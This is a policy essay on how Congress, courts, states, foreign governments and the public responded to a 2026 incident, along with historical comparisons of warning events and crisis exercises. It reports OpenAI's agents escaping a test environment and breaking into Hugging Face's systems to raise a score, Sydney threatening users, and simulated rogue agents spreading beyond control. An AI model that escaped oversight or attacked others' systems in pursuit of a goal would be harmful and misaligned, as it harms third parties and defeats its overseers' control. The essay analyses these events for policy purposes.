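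*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these three bills. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The fourth bill in the table is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September.

| Bill | Who checks the models | Whether the government could block one | AI that builds better AI | Sponsors |
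|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes, if the commerce secretary finds it unacceptably dangerous | The regulator could limit the rate of progress and require human oversight | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Yes, because advanced models need approval before release | No direct limit | Schiff (Democrat) |
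| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Yes, if it is dangerous | No direct limit | Trahan (Democrat), still in talks with Obernolte |
| Sanders–Casar ban | A new federal department | Yes, because it bans superintelligence outright | Pauses all advanced development | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) |

The MONITOR Act would replace the White House's informal pressure over releases with a licensing requirement. The FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the four because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

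The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the problem the break-in revealed. It would have evaluators test models before a company used them internally, whereas the June executive order applies only when a release is near. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, such as Hugging Face. But OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, so the evaluators would have to check how a company isolates its tests as well as how its models perform in them.

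The draft would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to address this directly, and think the regulator could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. The Sanders–Casar bill is much blunter. It also covers systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026). If today's models already have those traits, the bill would ban products that millions of people use and would have very little chance of passing. In November Casar called a narrower ban on AI that improves itself a priority for the next Congress.

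The bills also differ in how soon they would change anything. The Sanders–Casar pause would last until a regulator had set safety rules. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its duties would start after 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those duties would begin in September 2028, 26 months after the break-in. Eli Lifland thinks a race might leave governments only about a year to act. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts need a regulator that doesn't exist yet, so their main duties would also take time to start.

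By early December, Congress had not passed any statute on the safety of frontier models, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs after 3 January 2027. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which is more than the Democrats have. They also need Trump's signature, unless two thirds of both chambers vote to override him. But Trump signed the accord fifteen days after his post about a hoax, so his opposition may be less firm than it sounds.

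In July, the FRONTIER Act's backers proposed uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By contrast, none of the three December bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws, so states could still go further if Congress passed a weak one.

### Courts and state legislatures

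Courts offered a quicker route because a plaintiff can use an existing law. On 29 September, 71 days after OpenAI traced the break-in, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued the company in California under the state's computer-access law. The group is seeking an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's computer systems without permission, and is not asking for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

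California itself sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. It was the first American government to try to hold OpenAI legally responsible for the break-in, less than four months after it happened. Two months before the suit, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) had asked in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* why anybody should panic when existing laws were available. The two suits will test whether those laws are adequate.

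Existing law may not be enough. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told Hawley's subcommittee that negligence and product-liability claims might succeed, but that criminal statutes usually depend on what a human intended. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack. Ohm expected years of confusing cases and preferred a new law that would make developers liable, without proof of fault, when agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure. A court order against OpenAI wouldn't bind its competitors.

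State legislatures had less opportunity to respond, since most finish their work for the year before July. California's lawmakers introduced several AI bills on the first day of their new session in December. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) lists self-improving AI and independent oversight of frontier developers among the subjects, and reports that other states had passed or were considering AI measures. A lawyer quoted in the article names the break-in among the incidents behind the demand for rules. California and New York had passed their main frontier laws before the break-in, so states can claim some credit for acting early but little so far for responding to the warning.

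### Responses abroad

The EU had the strongest legal tools. The break-in plainly prompted the AI Office to question OpenAI about security incidents, but the office could back its questions with a penalty because the EU had passed the AI Act in 2024, without waiting for a disaster. This supports the view that AI safety needs governments now more than the view that governments would respond adequately after a warning, though demanding information falls far short of making a developer change how it trains its models.

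Britain's AI Security Institute also existed before the break-in, so it is not a response to the incident, but it gives the British government experts who can study what happened. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva is not a response either, since the General Assembly had set it up in August 2025.

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some that involve models and agents. Its commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). Judging by the title, competition with the United States is a likelier reason than the break-in. The controls would restrict only exports, so they wouldn't stop a Chinese developer from training a dangerous model in China.

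### What the public thought

Most Americans wanted rules for AI by the autumn. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites Quinnipiac polling in which 91% agreed that the United States should establish safety guardrails for AI and 74% said they didn't trust the leaders of AI companies.

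The 91% is less impressive than it looks, because the question included no tradeoff and hardly anybody is against guardrails. In the spring of 2025, more than a year before the break-in, Gallup did ask about a tradeoff and found that 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed AI development.

Pew has repeatedly asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following summer, and was still 50% in June 2025. The large shift therefore came after ChatGPT's release and before the events of 2026. By early June 2026, voters' worries had prompted a wave of Democratic bills in Congress, according to PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's poll,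 in which most Republican voters wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, also came before the break-in.

The polls used different questions, so they can't rule out a further rise in support after July. But a large majority already favoured regulation, and that hadn't been enough to produce a federal law. People may favour a rule without caring enough to vote on it. Sanders told CNN that AI became a major issue in the midterms, and if he is right, the events of 2026 had their largest effect on how much voters cared.

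### Whether the break-in or the resignation mattered more

Judging by the dates, Coxon's resignation moved Congress more than the break-in by OpenAI's agents did. One well-timed bill followed the break-in, and then Congress was quiet for seven weeks. A Senate investigation began within two days of his resignation. Solender writes that several bipartisan efforts appeared in the week after current and former employees spoke out, and that their warnings revived older proposals. Another bill would have the government track AI systems that improve themselves. Rep. Whitesides's office calls it a direct response to the "Pacing the Frontier" statement by AI company staff.

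The dates are a little misleading, though, because Congress is normally away in August and usually returns after Labor Day, which fell on the day before Coxon's announcement. Senators also can't have produced a nearly finished bill in two days, so the talks Gold described must have begun earlier. Hawley's investigation was about the break-in, even if the resignation helped decide when he announced it. When he and Democrat Richard Blumenthal demanded a vote on their own bill for federal testing, they wrote that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts". *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) mentions both the experts' warnings and the rogue agents.

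Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 with a similar warning, but Congress did very little without an incident to make it believable. In the summer of 2026, the incident alone didn't make Congress hurry either. There was far more activity once an insider's warning accompanied it. Anyone counting on a warning event should therefore expect to need an insider to explain it while legislators are paying attention. Laws that protect whistleblowers make this more likely, and California already has one.

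### Whether slowing down would help China

The main objection at the September hearing was that American restrictions would give China the lead. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause", and Gary Peters, a Democrat, shared the worry. Trump had written two weeks earlier that President Xi would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI".

Another Democrat, Ruben Gallego, doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let rogue agents run loose in its economy. This is a good point about what Chinese companies will be allowed to release to the public, but it is less reassuring about research. A government can keep agents away from its citizens and still race to build better ones in its own laboratories.

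The objection is also stronger against some rules than others. Suppose American companies are six months ahead, as Kokotajlo estimates, and a new law delays every release by a month for testing. If the companies keep working on the next model in the meantime, their lead in released models falls to five months and stays there. But if a law halved the speed of American progress while China's continued at full speed, the lead would be gone in a year. The fear of China is therefore a weak argument against testing, audits and liability, but a much better one against the Sanders–Casar pause or using the SAFE AI Act's power to limit the rate of progress. If Chinese developers depend on American advances less than Kokotajlo thinks, a long American slowdown would need an agreement with China, which Congress can't secure just by passing a bill.

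## When a warning has led to an adequate response

By early December 2026, four and a half months after OpenAI traced the break-in to its agents, Congress had several bills before it but passed none. It is too early to call that a failure. The Montreal Protocol was an adequate response, and it came into force more than three and a half years after scientists reported the ozone hole. But after five years, COVID-19 had led to no binding limit on dangerous pathogen research, so it would help to know what the successful warnings had in common.

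### Eight criteria for a useful warning

A post on LessWrong in 2026 proposed eight criteria for whether a warning about AI will lead to effective action:

- The event is likely to happen.
- It is timely, so that governments can still prevent a catastrophe.
- It is visceral, meaning that it makes a strong impression on people.
- It is sudden, because people get used to gradual change.
- It is unexpected, because an event that everyone predicted gives nobody a reason to think again.
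- People attribute it to AI, whether or not AI was really responsible.
- It makes people hostile to further AI development, not enthusiastic about it.
- A policy response is ready, and its advocates are in a position to push for it.

The post grades several possible disasters on the first seven. It leaves out the last because having a policy ready depends mostly on what people do beforehand.

An AI-assisted pandemic would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, which is probably why people mention it so often as a warning, but it would be hard to attribute to AI. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and after an AI-assisted pandemic they would also have to show that AI had made a real difference. A virus designed with AI might look natural, and its maker could have split the work across several accounts and models. The pandemic also might not turn people against AI, since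 AI would help to develop the vaccine. And governments might be too busy caring for the sick to deal with AI companies, which could continue their work almost as before.

An exercise gives this forecast some support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions that the research organisation RAND held with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and starts a pandemic. The participants knew that AI was involved, so attribution was not a problem. Yet the capability they most wanted was better biological surveillance and early warning, and they were divided over whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Better surveillance would be valuable, but it would not address the non-biological dangers that AI could pose.

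Military uses of AI do worse in the post's grading. Armies have adopted AI gradually and partly in secret, and officers who see it speed up their work tend to want more of it. Film of an armed robot controlling a crowd would be visceral, but the public might blame the police or the robot's manufacturer rather than AI. Generals would be alarmed if AI wrote software that let one drone beat ten others, but they would probably order it for their own forces.

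Attacks on infrastructure are the most promising of the three. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down and drivers queued for petrol. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians, but only for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. A disruption to daily life seems to make more of an impression than a clever attack. AI would also be fairly easy to blame, since attackers already use it. But people have expected such attacks for years, and AI companies can reply that defenders need the same abilities.

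Something like this happened after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, when the White House responded mainly with cyber defence.

The post concludes that there may well be no warning that produces an appropriate response. Its standard is strict because its writers want an immediate halt to frontier development. Someone who would be satisfied with outside testing and a power to block dangerous models doesn't need the public to turn against AI altogether, and would rate the responses to several of these disasters more highly.

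The break-in at Hugging Face meets these criteria quite well. It happened within days, OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, and members of Congress already had bills in progress. It was weakest on being visceral, because ordinary people didn't feel its effects as they would a petrol shortage.

### The warnings compared

The table applies the more measurable criteria to the warnings in the earlier cases, and also shows who lost money and whether the measures lasted. The times are counted until the first binding rule meant to reduce the danger of future events took effect, so emergency relief doesn't count.

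| Warning | First binding rule | Cause agreed? | Proposal ready? | Who lost money from the response | Did the measures last? | Adequate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 1945 | 18 years 2 months | Yes | Within a year, but the rivals disagreed | Nobody, since weapons budgets grew | The test ban did | No |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | 8 months | Yes | Yes | Hardly anybody | The test ban did, the limits on missiles did not | Partly |
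| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 19 months, after a freeze on licences | Yes, within 7 months | Partly | Reactor owners | Yes | Mostly |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | 3 years 7 months, with the first limits 6 months later | Only after the treaty was signed | Yes | CFC makers, until they could sell substitutes | Yes | Yes |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 6 months | Yes | Yes | Hardly anybody | Yes | No, since the first rule covered only reporting |
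| COVID-19, 2020 | 5 years 2 months | No | Yes | A few dozen research projects | Too early to tell | Not yet |
| Mythos, April 2026 | None after 8 months | Yes | Partly | Hardly anybody | Too early to tell | Not yet |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | None after 4½ months | Mostly | Yes | Nobody so far | Too early to tell | Not yet |

The number of deaths doesn't distinguish the warnings that led to an adequate response from those that didn't. COVID-19 killed millions of people and led to little prevention, while the ozone hole had hurt almost nobody when governments acted. Fukushima in 2011 had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but the international response was a non-binding action plan. Suddenness doesn't distinguish them either, since Hiroshima was sudden and the ozone hole had been growing for years.

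Agreement on the cause of a harm helps governments respond, but they can start without it, and it doesn't guarantee an adequate response. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still arguing about what was causing the ozone hole, then strengthened it once they had proof. After Hiroshima, nobody doubted that an atomic bomb had destroyed the city, but an arms race followed.

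The effect of having a proposal ready is harder to judge, because nearly every row has one. It seems nearly necessary but far from sufficient. The two quickest rules, after Chernobyl and the Cuban missile crisis, had been proposed beforehand, but they also required the least of anyone, so their speed can't be credited to preparation alone.

Money explains part of the pattern. CFC makers could sell replacements, while weapons laboratories had a financial reason to want the arms race to continue. But a weak lobby evidently doesn't guarantee a quick response, because the American government took five years to suspend funding for dangerous pathogen research, which had very little money behind it.

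Two conditions outside the eight criteria seem to matter more. One is an authority that already has the power to act. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could withhold licences after Three Mile Island, and the Environmental Protection Agency could act under a 1977 statute. The other is a way for people to keep most of what they wanted, as they did when refrigerators stopped using CFCs and reactors kept running under stricter rules. Governments had neither after Hiroshima. The United States has no regulator with such powers over frontier AI, and whether companies could keep most of what they want depends on how drastic the rule is.

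Hostility to the technology mattered less in these cases than the post suggests. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol weren't against refrigerators. Many Americans turned against nuclear power after 1979, but the improvements in operator training and inspection came largely from people who wanted to keep the reactors open. But neither case required anyone to stop using a technology altogether. If AI safety requires a halt, public hostility may matter much more.

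It is also unclear how much the discovery of the ozone hole sped up regulation. The American ban on CFC sprays took effect a little over four years after scientists predicted that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, and the first treaty limits applied a little over four years after scientists reported the hole. The comparison is rough, because sprays were easy to replace and a treaty needs many countries to agree. But it is a reason to be cautious about assuming that governments act only after an event.

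### The warnings people forget

These cases are not a fair sample. People cite the ozone hole in arguments about AI because governments dealt with it, and COVID-19 because many think governments didn't. We would therefore learn very little about how often warnings work by counting the successes.

People probably overestimate how often warnings work, because they remember the successes better than the failures. Suppose ten out of 100 warnings led to an adequate response. If historians remember all ten successes but only 20 of the 90 failures, the success rate will look like one in three instead of one in ten. Hardly anybody would know about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 if the same kind of valve hadn't stuck at Three Mile Island.

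The historical record is also biased in the opposite direction, because early action is easy to overlook. When an official requires a precaution and no accident follows, there is no event to remember. American reactors had containment buildings long before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but people learned how useful they were only when a core melted inside one. The record therefore makes governments look more dependent on disasters than they are.

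One way to reduce the problem is to study whole categories of event, as the political scientist Thomas Birkland did in *After Disaster* for earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He calls them "focusing events", sudden calamities that make citizens and policymakers give more attention to a problem and often press for solutions. Congress, for example, had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills. It passed the Oil Pollution Act less than 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska in March 1989.

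Birkland's next book distinguishes policy change from policy learning, according to the review *Lessons of Disaster* (2007). A legislature may pass a law because it has to be seen doing something, without learning anything about the problem. Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland* summarises a later finding that state and local governments do learn from disasters, but rarely.

A government can also learn from one kind of disaster and neglect another. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials concentrated on homeland security and paid less attention to natural hazards. According to the Scholars Strategy Network, Birkland and a co-author found that this shift helped weaken the country's ability to manage disasters, as became clear during Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The same could happen if a government responded to AI incidents by hiring hundreds of hacking experts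 but nobody who studies why AI agents misbehave.

In Birkland's model, learning depends on experience that accumulates over several events. This offers some hope if there are many AI warnings, and counts against the idea that each one only makes the public more bored. But somebody has to collect the experience, as the agencies that deal with hurricanes every year can do. AI incidents are also frequent, but companies know about many that officials never hear of. Laws that require incident reports could therefore make later warnings more useful, even if the first reports lead to nothing.

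### How much a disaster would change a sceptic's mind

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to find what would settle the argument about AI risk. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people who were worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. For eight weeks the participants read, debated online and held video calls with the other side. Over that time, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%.

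The institute also asked how their estimates would change if certain things happened by 2030. A serious AI incident, or "warning shot", would move the median sceptic from 0.10% to only 0.25%. Participants spent ten minutes or less on the question behind this figure, which people concerned about AI often find discouraging. Participants spent about an hour on a more severe version, in which AIs killed large numbers of people in two events, the second worse than the first. The median sceptic would then go to 1.3%, which is thirteen times the original estimate but still low.

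A small change in their estimates doesn't necessarily mean that sceptics would dismiss a disaster. Many of them thought that society would respond well if AI began to hurt people, so a disaster could show that AI is dangerous and also make a catastrophe less likely. Some of the worried participants may have had a similar thought. After an hour on the question, their median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was 17% if the two disasters happened and about 23% if they didn't. On an earlier, quick version of the question, the disasters had instead raised their estimate, to 37%. So even people who think about AI risk for a living weren't sure whether a disaster should raise or lower their estimate.

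One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement between the two groups was whether METR, or a similar group, would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. Such a finding would raise the median sceptic's forecast of extinction to 1%. The agents at Hugging Face escaped from a test and worked together, but they did so to get a better score, not to survive on their own. It would therefore be consistent for a sceptic to find the break-in worrying and hardly change their forecast.

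Both groups would be influenced most by people like themselves. The sceptics would change their estimates most if other superforecasters became worried, while the worried participants cared more about whether leading alignment researchers became optimistic. This suggests a warning needs to come from several kinds of people. Jacob Coxon's resignation got Congress's attention, but a senator who distrusts AI researchers might listen to a general or a banker.

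The study is small, and the institute chose its participants because they disagreed. They weren't legislators. A senator could vote for compulsory testing without believing that the chance of extinction is 20%, or even 1%.

### Officials in simulated crises

Exercises are a more direct way to see how officials might respond. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran in 2025. Current and former officials and policy analysts played the senior members of the National Security Council. They learned that a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading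 around the world.

The participants thought the United States should prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China was behind the attack, but get China's help in locking down networks as fast as possible if a rogue AI was. The government couldn't easily do both, so a wrong guess in the first week might bring the two countries close to war while the agents went on spreading. Attribution therefore matters more than the historical cases suggest, because after Three Mile Island nobody had to decide whether to retaliate.

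The participants also found that they had no plan, and didn't know which systems to unplug first or whether the government could shut down particular machines. Their priorities were to analyse AI systems quickly, make infrastructure more resilient and write a detailed response plan. These would help in the crisis, but none would stop a developer from training another agent of the same kind. That may reflect the exercise as much as the officials, since RAND designed it to find out what they would need in an emergency.

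*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes similar exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals used a fictional model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. The government had funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and harming a national asset. Officials had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. They also spent time debating whether they were in a crisis instead of dealing with it. Halfway through, another developer released an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the officials lost most of their influence.

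Afterwards, they wanted thresholds for declaring an emergency, independent experts and ways to cooperate quickly with other countries. RAND published these findings on 1 July 2026, the same month as the break-in, so no government had time to act on them before the break-in.

Real crises have followed a similar pattern. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) cites research by the think tank Chatham House on the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19. In each case, governments built the networks they needed only after the crisis had begun. The paper recommends naming a lead institution for each type of AI crisis in advance, which would cost very little.

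RAND has run 52 sessions across nine scenarios, according to Girven, so the evidence is growing. But a session lasts two hours, and the participants don't risk losing an election or a fortune over the result. They also tend to have some interest in AI or national security. A real cabinet might take longer to understand what was happening, though it would have a much stronger reason to try.

### Treating a warning as a bug

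The European officials' debate over whether they had a crisis is an example of a more general problem. The writer Gwern argues that a "warning shot" is a conclusion people draw, not something they observe. Because the worst didn't happen in a near miss, one person can decide that it was a close call and another that the danger was exaggerated. People who say they will worry about AI once there is a warning shot may only mean that they will worry once something convinces them.

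Gwern's example is Sydney, the Microsoft Bing chatbot personality that threatened some users in 2023. Sydney couldn't carry out its threats, so people laughed, and Microsoft could treat the threats as a fault to patch. Adults can laugh when a small child threatens to kill them because the child can't do it either, but also because they know that nearly all children grow up to be harmless, and nobody has comparable experience of how AI systems turn out.

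Engineers make aircraft safer by fixing one fault after another, as long as they find out what caused each one. On the website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, worked out what had probably gone wrong and rebuilt it. Six of the seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. By contrast, Yudkowsky and Soares write that when an AI misbehaves, the company retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning what went wrong inside.

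OpenAI did somewhat better than that after the break-in, because it found a training run that had reinforced the habit of searching for hidden files. Engineers can learn from this when the habit became stronger, but not how the model represents it or whether it will reappear in another form. A patch that removes the symptom could make things worse, because it would also remove the evidence that would have persuaded people to look for the cause.

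The best remedy is to write down beforehand what would count as a warning and what should follow. If a government had said in 2025 that it would restrict internal testing once agents broke out of a test and attacked another company, officials would have found it harder to call the break-in a security bug. They could still have changed their minds, but would have had to do so publicly.

### Warnings that start a race

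Officials can also take a warning seriously and respond by making the danger worse. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. An American admiral dismissed it as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch", but the public was frightened, because if a Soviet rocket could put a satellite into orbit, another could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States.

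Americans already knew vaguely about the Soviet hydrogen bomb and the test of a long-range missile in the summer of 1957, but seeing Sputnik launched into orbit that October made the threat feel real. Within a year Congress had created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which put large sums into science and language teaching. By 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget was three times its level before the launch.

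Sputnik was an excellent warning by most of the eight criteria. It was sudden, surprising and easy to attribute, and it led to a quick and lasting response. But it made people enthusiastic about rockets rather than hostile to them, and the United States and the Soviet Union both built more missiles. The satellites that followed did later help them check each other's compliance with arms treaties. A Chinese AI that astonished Washington might well increase enthusiasm for AI in the same way.

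The race model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* helps explain why companies might also respond in this way. In a simplified version, there are two companies, and one of them is sure to build a powerful AI. Success is worth 100 to the winner, and a disaster is worth −100 to each company, whichever one causes it. If each company's AI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the winner's expected payoff is 90 − 10 = 80 and the loser's is −10, so winning is better by 90.

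If a frightening incident persuades both that they would each lose 1,000 in a disaster, the winner can expect 90 − 100 = −10 and the loser −100. Both are worse off, but the expected loss from a disaster is the same for each, so winning is still better by 90 and neither has any more reason to hold back.

The result is worse if each company thinks that it is the more careful one. Suppose a company puts its own risk at 10% and its rival's at 20%. The incident raises the advantage of winning over losing from 100 to 190, because the company now has a stronger reason to keep a powerful AI out of its rival's hands. This is realistic, since most people think they are more careful than their competitors.

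The model leaves out the possibility that both stop. Its author concludes that a warning by itself won't change the race, but could help if it led to rules that changed the payoffs, such as liability for the company that causes the harm. Amodei's behaviour after the break-in fits this quite well. He asked for an agreement, and later a law, that would bind his rivals too, rather than simply stopping.

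### Whether a law would arrive in time

Even a government that reads a warning correctly needs time to legislate, and then companies need time to comply. Most duties in the SAFE AI Act, the bill that comes closest to addressing the break-in, would begin 18 months after it became law. Nobody knows how long Congress would take to pass it, but Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act less than eight months after Enron collapsed, and the Oil Pollution Act about 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill. The EU's AI Act took 40 months from proposal to entry into force. The table adds 18 months to each of these three periods and counts from July 2026.

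| If the law takes as long as | It would pass in | Most duties would begin in | Time since the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (8 months) | March 2027 | September 2028 | 26 months |
| Oil Pollution Act (17 months) | December 2027 | June 2029 | 35 months |
| EU AI Act (40 months) | November 2029 | May 2031 | 58 months |

The first row is optimistic, because the new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027 and Trump may not sign the bill. Even that timeline would be slow compared with AI progress. In May 2024, 26 months before the break-in, OpenAI had not yet released its first reasoning model, and nobody had a system that could send hundreds of cooperating agents into another company's computers. A law written for the AI of that time could easily have missed the danger.

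Forecasters have also tended to underestimate the speed of AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

If Kokotajlo's median forecast is right, AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. The main duties would begin about three months before that on the fastest schedule in the table, and after it on the other two. Lifland estimates about one year between automated coding and an AI capable of taking over, which allows even less time, since every schedule takes at least two years. Both men could be wrong by several years, in which case a law passed in 2027 might be early enough.

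Congress could shorten the 18-month delay, which doesn't apply to the bill's emergency powers. Some delay is reasonable, because a new regulator has to hire people and write standards. The Oil Pollution Act gave shipowners 25 years, until 2015, to get rid of the last single-hulled tankers, but delay is riskier with AI because it is becoming more powerful every few months.

Passing the law before the warning, as the EU did, would save the most time. If Congress had passed something like the SAFE AI Act in January 2025, most of its duties would have taken effect in July 2026, the month the agents got out.
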